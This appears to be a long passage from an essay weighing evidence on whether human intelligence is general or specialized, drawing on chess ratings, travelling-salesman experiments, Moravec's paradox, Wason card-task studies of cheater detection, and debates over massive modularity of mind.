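Chess ratings give a rough sense of the gap. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player, reached a peak rating of 2882 in 2014. The strongest engines are rated around 3,600. With a difference of about 720 points, Carlsen at his best could expect roughly three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. This estimate is only approximate because engine ratings come from games between engines.

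Goldfeder and colleagues dispute the argument that human intelligence must be general because people can train for anything. Their example is Carlsen, who represents the most that training can do for a human chess player. Writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

But engines, too, are good at chess only relative to other players. Nobody has solved the game, so nobody knows how far the best engines are from perfect play. Writing a strong program is easy now because people spent decades working out how. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best player within ten years, and it took about three times as long.

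Hassabis granted that Carlsen does not play optimally, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move, but found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all. LeCun could reply that people invented chess to suit themselves. It has 32 pieces on 64 squares, few enough to take in at a glance, so it might fit within a narrow range of abilities. This reply works less well against Hassabis's other examples, modern science and the Boeing 747, because nobody designed the flow of air over a wing to suit human minds.

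Chollet explains why skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess or with a specific talent for it, so a strong human player must have used some broader ability to learn it. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess requires of people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need them too. Deep Blue won without them. Its engineers used their own general ability to design its methods, which worked only for chess and similar board games.

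### Finding the shortest route

Engines beat people at every kind of chess position, so chess is weak evidence about which problems suit the human mind. Route-finding is more informative because people do well on one version of the problem and badly on a closely related one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of a set of points once and returns to the start. A set of n points has (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, which is 181,440 for ten points and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty. A computer that checked a thousand tours a second would take three minutes to check every tour of ten points and almost two million years for twenty.

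Chollet uses the travelling salesperson problem to argue that people do well on puzzles that resemble navigation, which evolution prepared them for, and poorly on others. In *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) report two experiments from 1996 on the version that people do well. In the first, 45 people drew tours of 10 points, and in the second, 20 people drew tours of 20 points. Participants had up to five minutes for each problem.

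The table shows how much longer their tours were than the shortest possible tour, and gives the same figure for three simple rules. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited point. The other two rules begin with a loop around the outermost points, like a rubber band stretched around pegs, and pull it in to the remaining points one at a time. One picks the point that adds the least distance, and the other picks the point that makes the widest angle.

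| Tour | Ten points | Twenty points |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Average nearest-neighbour | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Best human | 0% | 1.5% |
| Best nearest-neighbour | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Rubber band, least added distance | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Rubber band, widest angle | 4.3% | 11.0% |

Comparing averages is fairest, because the best human tour is the best of 45 or 20 attempts, while the rubber-band rules were run only once on each ten-point problem. People's solutions were very similar. Of 455 tours, 449 joined the outermost points in order and only 11 had lines that crossed. People who did well on one problem were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next.

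People also cope with much larger problems. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people one problem at each of twelve sizes, from 10 to 120 points. Beyond 70 points, the average tour levelled off at about 11% longer than the best one the researchers could find. Each additional point added about 1.7 seconds to the time people took. The number of possible tours grows far faster, so people cannot have compared more than a tiny share of them.

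When people were given 120 points in a square, their tours were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest one. By a rough estimate, a random tour would be about seven times as long as the shortest. Chollet writes that people often do no better than random search on very large problems. If so, those problems must be larger than these.

*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the problem, collected over 20 million tours from 1,107 people, an average of nearly 19,000 each. The problems had between 10 and 24 points, and the tours were about 10% longer than the shortest possible. That is worse than in 1996, perhaps because people worked faster. The researchers found the shortest tours with Concorde, a program that has solved problems with as many as 85,900 points, so machines are far ahead even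 on the version of the problem that suits people.

Yan and colleagues also measured how closely various methods reproduced human tours. On a combined score for shared connections, order and shape, the shortest tour resembled people's tours more than a randomly chosen person's tour did. Nearest-neighbour tours resembled them much less. People seem to aim for something close to the shortest tour and miss it in different ways, although the researchers found some shared deviations.

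### Longest tours and changed distances

People's skill at finding short tours could come from a specific ability to find short routes or from general spatial intelligence. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) reasoned that if the skill came from general spatial intelligence, people should be equally good at finding the longest tour. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short tours than long ones. When looking for long tours, they did significantly worse than the furthest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the most distant unvisited point. Untrained adults reliably beat simple rules at finding short tours on problems of up to 60 points.

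This result supports both the modular and the narrow readings. The two tasks use the same kind of points and have the same number of possible tours, but people could do only one of them well. Chronicle and colleagues consider the result consistent with a specific, inherent ability to find short routes.

Finding the longest tour need not be harder for a computer than finding the shortest, even if people find it harder. *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* (Fekete, 2016) shows that when distances follow a grid of streets, a program can find the longest tour in time proportional to the number of points. But with straight-line distances between points on a sphere, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

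However, a general ability would not have to be equally good at both tasks. Everyone has years of practice at taking short routes and almost nobody has looked for a long one, so practice could produce the same difference as an inborn mechanism. Short tours are also easier to judge by eye, because a short tour makes a simple outline with no crossings, while a long one crosses the middle so often that the lines are hard to tell apart.

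In *Investigating the role of the visual system*, Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019) tried to separate the contribution of vision from that of other kinds of thinking. They divided 91 students into three groups and gave each student 30 maps of 50 points.

- The first group saw points of one colour and had to find the shortest tour. Their tours were 12.6% longer than the best on average.
- The second group saw 25 red points and 25 blue points, but the colours made no difference. Their average was 12.7%.
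- The third group saw the same coloured points, but moving between colours cost twice the distance on the screen. Their tours cost 20.7% more than the best on average.

The researchers gave the same maps to a computer model of the visual system, which groups points into clusters within clusters and plans the tour from the large scale to the small. It used only the distances on the screen. On the ordinary maps its tours were 14.2% longer than the best, similar to the students', but when colours mattered they were 34.5% worse than the best. The change of rule added about 20 percentage points to the model's error and only about eight to the students'. If the model represents human vision fairly well, the students had some other way to handle a rule that their visual system could not represent.

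Performance on the coloured maps also varies widely between people. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, found errors ranging from 3% to 32% on problems of the same kind. Several people visited all the points of one colour before the other, changing colour only twice, the minimum for a round trip. Another person changed colour 22 times on average.

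The best result, 3%, is much better than the students' average on ordinary maps in the earlier experiment, so a person can do well even with an unfamiliar rule. Performance varied significantly less on ordinary maps than on coloured ones. A perceptual skill that everyone shares would explain why people do about equally well on ordinary maps, and deliberate reasoning, which some people do better than others, would explain the spread on coloured ones. If so, people have both a specialized ability and a more general but less efficient one.

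### Long multiplication and the fourth dimension

Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a task that needs more working memory than people have. The method taught in schools requires 100 single-digit multiplications and produces ten rows of about eleven digits each to be added. Nobody can hold that many digits in mind without special training. A computer chip does the calculation in about a billionth of a second.

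Most people who learned long multiplication at school could get the answer in several minutes with pencil and paper. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers in their heads. Chollet acknowledges in a footnote that tools and cooperation make people more general, but he considers the gain incremental and fundamentally different from universality.

People disagree about whether the pencil should count. LeCun is mostly talking about what a brain can do by itself, while Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine allows the brain as much memory as it needs. A computer's processor also holds only a small amount of data at once and keeps the rest in separate memory chips, but nobody calls it specialized for that reason. If we are comparing a person with a whole computer, it seems fair to let the person use paper.

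As his other example, Chollet writes that people are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four or more. He attributes this to people's reliance on perception, which draws on brain mechanisms that evolved for navigating in two dimensions. He cites no experiment on four-dimensional puzzles, though few people would expect to do well at them.

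A computer can represent a packing problem in four dimensions much as it does in three, by giving each point one more coordinate. People can also use coordinates, without picturing the shapes, to work out that the distance between (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 2, and that a four-dimensional cube has 2^4 = 16 corners. But packing four-dimensional blocks this way would be very slow, so someone who cannot use vision loses most of their speed and keeps some ability to solve the problem.

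### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. He thought that the parts of the brain that control the senses and movement contain a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people have not yet mastered it. In his view, abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult and only seems so because people are bad at it.

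LeCun used the paradox on the podcast, saying that computers mastered calculus and other supposedly intellectual tasks decades ago, while robots still could not do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the tasks people find easiest are the ones most critical to their survival, which are not always the simplest, and that this "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality." A person who finds walking, seeing and talking easy may conclude that the human mind can handle anything, when these are just the abilities that have been evolving longest.

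Moravec's paradox is a good answer to the claim that humans must be general because everyday life feels easy. It is weaker evidence that human ability is narrow, because it depends on which tasks people compare. The table adds some tasks that the usual statement of the paradox leaves out.

| | Machines could do it by 1988 | Machines could not do it in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Old in evolution | Keeping level in flight, chasing a warm target | Walking over rough ground, recognizing a cup |
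| Recent | Arithmetic, checkers | Translating a novel well, finding a proof of a famous conjecture unaided |

Support for Moravec's paradox, the idea that evolutionarily older abilities are harder for machines than newer ones, depends on which tasks we compare. Checkers and walking fit the pattern, but autopilots and translating novels reverse it, because machines were good at flying, which birds had done for over a hundred million years, and bad at translation that only educated people can do. Early AI researchers chose games and algebra because they considered them signs of intelligence, and they were surprised when seeing and walking turned out to be harder. Tasks that were easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, surprised nobody. Without a fair sample of tasks, we cannot use the paradox to judge how well the evolutionary age of an ability predicts its difficulty for machines.

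Moravec's explanation is also compatible with a general human intelligence. If people used a general ability to reason for anything that has no dedicated machinery in the brain, they would be slow and unreliable at chess compared with a machine built for it, much as a computer runs a program more slowly when it has to simulate another computer's chips. So people would be poor at recently invented tasks whether their intelligence was general or narrow. The two accounts differ over how many such tasks people can learn. If a single new capacity for abstract thought works for chess, calculus and contract law, that capacity is fairly general.

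### The contrast in late 2026

Machines can now do much more of the abstract work that was beyond them in 1988. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line. The conjecture, which dates from 2002, implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson also reports a second OpenAI proof, which shows that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

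These proofs fit Moravec's view that abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult. The first is also better evidence of human limits than chess is, since specialists had wanted a proof of the conjecture for over twenty years without finding one. But the proofs do not fit a simple division between old abilities that machines lack and recent ones that they have, because computers could do arithmetic for decades before they could produce proofs like these.

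Machines have also caught up with people in some areas of perception. In 2019, Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive a car from plain examples. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, although they use much additional engineering, such as detailed maps. LeCun's December 2025 comparison of robots with cats is about a wider set of physical skills, including moving around in unmapped places.

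The rest of the contrast may owe as much to how machines learn as to how humans evolved. Language models can learn from centuries of written mathematics, but almost nobody has written down how to pick up a wet glass. A program can also test a proof within seconds and easily try again, while a robot that breaks the glass needs a new one before its next attempt. Chess is similar to mathematics because an engine can play millions of games against itself.

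LeCun's view of language models is close to this. The Decoder reports his argument that models trained on text will not master the real world because it is far more complicated than text. If he is right, the paradox is partly due to training data, and that part tells us little about whether human intelligence is specialized.

### What being outperformed shows

The experiments on long tours show that people can do badly at a task without lacking the ability to do it. Participants did worse than the furthest-neighbour rule, which they could have followed perfectly with a ruler if somebody had explained it. Still, their failure to find a good method under the test conditions is a real limit.

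A machine can outscore people because it is faster, has a larger memory or uses a method that people have not thought of. To show that people lack a general ability, we would instead need to find many tasks that a machine of modest size can learn but that people cannot get better at, however long they practise and whatever tools they use. Chess and multiplication don't qualify, because people improve greatly at chess with practice and at multiplication with pencil and paper.

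LeCun's explanation of why people are bad at chess is also a problem for Kelly, who thinks intelligence is not a quantity that a machine could have more of. LeCun says people lack speed and memory, and a machine can have more of both. If this lack also limits people in many other domains, a faster machine with more memory could be better than people in all of those domains.

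## Experiments on reasoning and the theory that the mind is made of modules

The travelling salesman experiments suggested that people have a specialized ability to find short routes and a slower, more general one to fall back on. Some psychologists think specialized abilities account for most of human thought, including reasoning. Their theory is the best-developed scientific version of the claim that the mind is made of modules. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with a four-card puzzle.

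### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate with his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, last revised 2025) lists the nine features he attributed to modules. A system is a module in Fodor's sense if it has most of them to a noticeable degree.

- It deals with only one kind of content, such as faces or colours.
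- It runs automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
- The person is not aware of its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
- It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. Fodor called this informational encapsulation and considered it more or less essential.
- Its output is fairly simple. It might identify a dog, but not a proton.
- It has its own dedicated circuits in the brain.
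- Damage can disable it and leave other abilities intact.
- It develops in much the same order and at much the same age in all children.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is an example of encapsulation. Two lines of equal length have arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both, so the visual system seems unable to use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

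Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that central thought, which people use to decide what to believe and do, was not. He reasoned that any fact might turn out to be relevant to any belief. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists' estimates of the Sun's age seemed to leave too little time for evolution. A module that held only biological information could not have detected the problem. People also judge a new idea by how well it fits with everything else they believe, which a module could not do because it has access to only limited information.

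If Fodor was right, the mind's peripheral systems, such as vision, are modular, while the central systems used for reasoning are general. Even the peripheral systems may be less fixed than he supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that childhood experience affects how the visual system develops.

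### Massive modularity

Other researchers extended the idea of modules to central thought, which Fodor had left out. In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) name Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Donald Symons, Steven Pinker and Dan Sperber among those who proposed that reasoning, judgment and decision-making might be modular too. Most of them work in evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms by the problems they evolved to solve. The proposal became known as massive modularity. Sperber set it out in detail in 1994. In his 2001 paper *In defense of massive modularity*, he called it "an extremist thesis".

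Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, give the main argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the human mind by favouring people who solved certain recurring problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators.
2. Success means something different for each problem. Cosmides and Tooby imagine an engineer who designs a woman with only one set of standards, the ones for choosing nutritious food. When she looks for a partner, she picks a goat cheese pizza or a giant chocolate bar.
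3. Experience cannot supply these standards, because nothing in the environment tells an organism what should count as success.
4. Even with the right standards, a learner with no built-in assumptions would have far too many possibilities to consider.
5. Selection therefore favoured many specialized mechanisms over one general one. Cosmides and Tooby think there could be hundreds or even thousands.

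Symons made the second point more bluntly, arguing that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem to solve.

The fourth step is about what computer scientists call combinatorial explosion. Suppose a woman feels sick in the evening and remembers 30 things about her day, including five foods, a bus ride and a new pair of shoes. If any combination of the 30 could be the cause, she has more than a billion combinations to consider. If she assumes that something she ate was the cause, only 31 remain. If she also assumes that it was a single food, and that unfamiliar foods are the most likely causes, she may be able to identify it immediately. Cosmides and Tooby say that people and other animals have a mechanism for learning food aversions with such assumptions built in.

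Cosmides and Tooby's argument is close to Kelly's engineering rule about all-purpose devices. They write that nobody would cut planks with a screwdriver or turn screws with a saw. But they reach a different conclusion about the range of problems a mind can solve, which they think grows with each specialized mechanism it adds. They cite the psychologist William James, who argued in 1892 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer.

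The argument works well against a blank slate, but less well against a learner with a few broad assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Neural networks designed for images can also learn from tables of airline delays, so the same assumptions can help with very different problems. Cosmides and Tooby also say that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without built-in assumptions about language. Large language models have since learned grammar without any built-in rules for it, although they needed thousands of times as many words as a child hears. This shows that a more general learner can learn grammar, but not that children learn it that way.

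The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another alternative, from the philosopher Richard Samuels, in which evolution might have produced a small number of general mechanisms that can draw on a library of specialized programs. The different problems in Cosmides and Tooby's argument would then require different knowledge and goals, but not different mechanisms.

### The four-card test

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that is now one of the most common tests of human reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, B, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it must have a 4 on the other. The task is to choose only the cards that need turning over to find out whether any card breaks the rule.

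The answer is A and 7. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. There is no need to turn over the 4, because the rule allows anything on its other side, but an A on the other side of the 7 would break the rule. Wason reported in 1983 that only 4 to 10% of people get this right.

The puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Each card now represents a person in a bar and shows their drink on one side and their age on the other.

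| Letters and numbers | People in a bar | Does it need turning over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Yes, because the other side might show the wrong number, or someone too young |
| B | Drinking cola | No, because the rule is not about this letter or drink |
| 4 | 25 years old | No, because anything on the other side is allowed |
| 7 | 16 years old | Yes, because the other side might show an A, or a beer |

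The two versions have the same logical structure, yet in a 1982 experiment in Florida, about three-quarters of the students solved the one about beer. If people reasoned with rules of logic that apply to any content, the change of subject should have made little difference. Many psychologists at the time thought familiarity explained the difference, because people have seen or heard of under-age drinkers and so can easily think of the case that breaks the rule.

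Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that the drinking rule is easy because it is about cheating. She defined a social contract as a rule that requires people to give something up, or meet a requirement, to receive a benefit. A cheater takes the benefit without doing either. Models of how cooperation evolves imply that it cannot last unless individuals can detect cheaters, so she predicted that humans have a mechanism for detecting them.

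Earlier results fitted Cosmides's prediction. She counted 16 experiments that used ordinary social contracts, and in all of them people did substantially better than on the abstract puzzle. They did so in only three of the 19 experiments that used other everyday subjects, such as food and transport.

### Cosmides's experiments

To separate the effect of cheating from the effect of familiarity, Cosmides invented cultures with unfamiliar rules. One rule allowed only men with tattooed faces to eat cassava root. She put this rule into two stories. In one, the rule was a social contract in which cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man had to earn, and the tattoo was the requirement. In the other, the rule only described what people did, perhaps because men with tattoos lived where cassava grew.

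Four experiments each tested 24 Harvard undergraduates, who solved four problems apiece. The social contract was a law in two of the experiments and a private exchange between two people in the other two.

Cosmides also reversed the rule in two of the experiments, to test whether the stories about cheating merely helped people think logically. The reversed rule was "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who does not eat cassava can break this rule, so the correct cards are "tattoo" and "no cassava". But a cheater is still a man who eats cassava without a tattoo, so someone looking for cheaters would choose "cassava" and "no tattoo", which is logically wrong.

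| Problem | Cards chosen | Law | Private exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | Cheater cards, also logically correct | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule | Logically correct | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract rule | Logically correct | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar rule about transport | Logically correct | 46% | 38% |
| Reversed social contract | Cheater cards, logically wrong | 67% | 75% |
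| Reversed social contract | Logically correct | 4% | 0% |

Only one of the 48 students who saw a reversed social contract gave the logical answer. Most chose the cards that would expose a cheater, a combination almost nobody chose for any other problem. Familiarity cannot explain this, since no student had seen the rule before. Familiarity may still have some effect, because students did better on the familiar rule about transport than on the unfamiliar descriptive rules.

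These results are strong evidence that content affects reasoning but weaker evidence for an inborn mechanism, and Cosmides acknowledges that her experiments did not test where the ability comes from. Students could have learned it, since by the age of 20 they have had years of practice at noticing who has not paid their share. A general reasoner who understood the story would also look for men who eat cassava without a tattoo.

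### Permission and relevance

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already offered an explanation based on learning. They proposed in 1985 that people learn from experience how permission of any kind works: to be allowed to do something, you must first meet a condition. A permission rule need not involve a cost, a benefit or a cheater.

They tested the rule that a sealed letter must carry a 20-cent stamp. When the problem included the reason for the rule, 85 to 90% of people chose the right cards, compared with 55 to 60% when it did not. They also tested a rule with no particular content, that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". For this rule, 61% of people chose the right cards, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers.

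Cosmides objected that these rules were social contracts as well. The explanation for the postal rule was that the post office wanted more profit from personal mail, so sealing a letter was a benefit that cost extra. She then tested permission rules with and without a benefit. One rule was that students assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In the social-contract story, Grover High was a better school and living in Grover City was a cost. In the other story, the rule helped the board of education send the right number of teachers to each school. Participants answered correctly 75% of the time with the first story and 30% with the second. When she repeated the comparison with unfamiliar rules, including one about cassava root, the figures were 80% and 45%.

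However, the social-contract version also suggested that somebody might have cheated on purpose, while the other suggested that somebody might have made a mistake. Readers who expect deliberate cheating have a clearer idea of whom to look for, so the difference in scores may not be entirely due to costs and benefits.

People also do well with rules about safety, such as the rule that anyone who cleans up spilt blood must wear gloves. Nobody here receives a benefit from somebody else. Cosmides and Tooby attribute such results to a second specialized mechanism, for avoiding hazards. They may be right, but the theory becomes harder to test if its supporters can propose another mechanism for each new kind of rule that people handle well.

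In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue that people's choices depend on how they understand language. In their account, people work out what the rule implies, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop when they reach something that seems worth checking. Then they choose the cards that could check it. A rule about A and 4 brings to mind a card with an A and a 4, so people choose "A" and "4". A rule about beer brings to mind a 16-year-old with a beer, so people choose "beer" and "16 years old".

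If this is right, people should be able to solve the puzzle on any subject, as long as the story draws attention to the case that would break the rule. Sperber and colleagues supported this prediction with four experiments. One was about a machine that printed cards with numbers on one side and letters on the other. It had been printing the wrong letter on the back of cards with a 6, and a repairman said he had fixed it. In the easiest version, more than half the participants chose the right cards, even though the problem involved no cheating, permission or danger.

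Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, tested the same rule both as a description and as an obligation. In both cases, they could get people to make either the usual mistake or the correct choice. They concluded that the card puzzle is unsuitable for testing general claims about human reasoning. This counts against Cosmides's conclusions and against those of anyone who uses the abstract version to argue that people are bad at logic.

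Dan Sperber, who took part in this work, had himself proposed massive modularity. He thought the mind contains modules but doubted that the card puzzle was good evidence for one particular module.

### The patient R.M.

Studies of people with brain damage can test the theory regardless of how people learned to solve the puzzle. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which Cosmides and Tooby founded, points out that the earlier evidence came from people with intact brains in industrialized countries. If brain damage could remove the ability to detect cheaters but leave similar reasoning intact, the two would have to rely on at least partly different mechanisms.

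In 2002, Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and two colleagues described a patient known as R.M. who seemed to fit this description. The Washington Post's *Human brain wired to spot cheaters* (2002) reported that he had damage to the limbic system, which processes emotional and social information. R.M. solved 70% of the card problems about safety precautions but only 39% of those about social contracts. People without brain damage found the two kinds about equally easy.

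R.M.'s results are a problem for Cheng and Holyoak's theory. Both kinds of rule require a person to meet a condition before doing something, so if people used a single understanding of permission for both, R.M. should have done equally badly on them. His results are also hard for Sperber and colleagues to explain, unless the damage made it difficult for him to understand stories about exchange.

They are less useful for deciding how specialized the damaged mechanism was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who observed that people with this kind of deficit have other social difficulties too. The damage may have affected a broad ability to understand people, which they use to detect cheaters among other things. R.M. was also a single patient with extensive damage, and the result would be more convincing if several other patients showed the same pattern,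 or if one showed the opposite.

In another study from 2002, Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave card problems to Shiwiar people, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar chose the cards that could reveal a cheater about as often as Harvard students did. This result makes Western schooling an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out learning, because children in every society have experience of exchange.

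### What infants expect

Adults have had decades to learn, so some researchers look for inborn mechanisms in babies. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, believes that from early in life all humans have a small set of expectations about objects, agents (beings that act on goals), number and the geometry of space. She calls these expectations "core knowledge".

Babies cannot describe what they expect, but they tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Cosmides and Tooby summarize some of the findings. By two and a half months, infants treat something as one object when it holds together, has a boundary and moves as a unit, even if its parts have different colours and textures. They are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Babies less than ten minutes old turn to follow a face-like pattern, but not a scrambled version of it.

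The newborns' preference for faces is hard to attribute to learning. The expectations about objects might be learned, because a ten-week-old baby has already spent hundreds of hours looking at the world. Researchers also disagree about whether a longer look always means surprise, since babies sometimes look longer at a display just because it is new.

Chollet designed his test for machines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to require only core knowledge and nothing that people have to be taught, such as words. He wanted to measure how efficiently people and programs learn, so he needed to limit how much anyone could gain from prior knowledge. Each problem has a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, a line might grow across the grid until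 it meets an obstacle.

ARC shows how domain-specific knowledge can support a more general ability. A baby's expectation that solid objects block each other is only about objects, but a person can combine it with counting and symmetry to find a new rule that the test's designer made up. If core knowledge is inborn, the mind is not a blank slate, but we can infer little from this about how many different problems people can learn to solve.

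### Objections and looser definitions

In a 2000 book, Fodor objected to the idea that the whole mind is made of modules. If every mechanism handles only one kind of content, something has to send each new problem to the right mechanism. A cheater detector, for example, needs to receive situations that involve an exchange. But whatever picks out those situations has to process situations of every kind, so it cannot be domain-specific.

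The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. Molecules float about in a cell, and each enzyme binds only to those that fit its shape, so nothing has to send each molecule to the right enzyme. In the same way, information from the senses might enter a shared workspace where every module can reach it, and each module would respond only to information of a certain kind.

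Barrett's model removes the need for a central dispatcher, but recognizing an exchange is much harder than recognizing a shape. Cosmides notes that a fish that feeds on the parasites of larger fish only has to recognize its host. Humans exchange tools, food, information and favours, and they keep inventing new things to trade. She therefore expects the human mechanism to work with anything that people see as a cost or a benefit. Such a mechanism is specialized in one sense, but it applies to a very broad range of things, including cassava root, postage stamps and school places.

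In his 2005 book *Adapting Minds*, the philosopher David Buller objected to the idea that genes specify the modules. He argued that experience shapes much of the brain's circuitry, and that evolution gave people a flexible brain that develops specialized circuits as it needs them, much as the immune system produces antibodies against the diseases it encounters. An adult could then have a specialized mechanism for something that did not exist during human evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that many supporters of massive modularity do not require modules to be inborn, and that specific genes do affect how parts of the cortex develop.

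Supporters have also given up many of Fodor's nine features. Barrett and Kurzban define a module simply as a mechanism specialized for some function. Pinker, in comments published in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), calls "module" a misleading metaphor and says the real subject is specialization. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Moderately Massive Modularity* that the mind is massively but not wholly modular.

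The looser definition is easier to defend, since few people believe that the brain has no specialized parts. But it makes the theory less relevant to the dispute over general intelligence. A mechanism could be specialized for holding information in mind while a person works on a problem, or for finding patterns, whatever the subject. It would be both domain-general and a module by Barrett and Kurzban's definition.

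Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think that the whole debate rests on a confusion over the word "modular". Evolutionary psychologists use it to mean functionally specialized, while their critics use it to mean cut off from the rest of the mind, so a mind could be modular in one sense and not in the other. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, objects that most supporters of massive modularity also claim that modules are domain-specific, which leaves a real question about how much of the mind works on only one kind of content.

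The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no compelling general argument for massive modularity and little direct evidence of modules in high-level thought. The case for modules in perception is stronger, though still disputed.

### Improvisation

Cosmides and Tooby believe that people can solve problems their ancestors never faced. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They believe that humans have both, and that no other species has nearly as much improvisational intelligence.

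They compare a bison with a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa. The bison finds food using mechanisms for recognizing and judging grass that are much the same in every bison. The hunter tips his arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Evolution could not have prepared him for this, because most humans have never lived near the beetle. He gets meat by combining several facts that are true only in one place or at certain times.

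Cosmides and Tooby find this ability deeply puzzling. Natural selection can build a mechanism around a fact only if the fact stays true for many generations and across most of a species' range. A more general mechanism also has to search more possibilities. It therefore seems that evolution could produce either minds that do a few things well or minds that do everything badly.

They propose that a mind can solve this problem by using many specialized mechanisms together, with each one narrowing the search for the others. It also needs what they call a scope syntax, a way of keeping track of where, when and under what conditions a piece of information holds. The hunter has to remember that the larva is poisonous but the adult beetle is not. If he imagines a plan or hears a rumour, he has to keep it separate from what he knows to be true.

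A scope syntax would have to work with information about beetles, arrows, neighbours and anything else, so at least this part of the mind looks domain-general. Cosmides and Tooby also accept that a mind able to improvise would, as a by-product, be able to pursue many goals that do nothing for survival, such as chess and contract law. They write that the result resembles the traditional idea of general-purpose intelligence, although they think different machinery produces it.

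The leading defenders of massive modularity therefore reject the view that human intelligence is narrow, even though the individual mechanisms can be very narrow. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of colour vision, which corrects for changes in natural light, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset. This correction fails under the sodium lamps in some car parks, where red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. But a driver who cannot recognise her red car by its colour can still find it by its number plate.

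## Learning skills that evolution could not have prepared

A driver who finds her car by its number plate uses a skill that none of her Stone Age ancestors had. People also learn algebra, flying and programming, which is hard to explain if human ability is narrow. But a century of psychological evidence seems to favour specialization, because getting better at one skill usually does little to improve any other.

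### Practice rarely spreads

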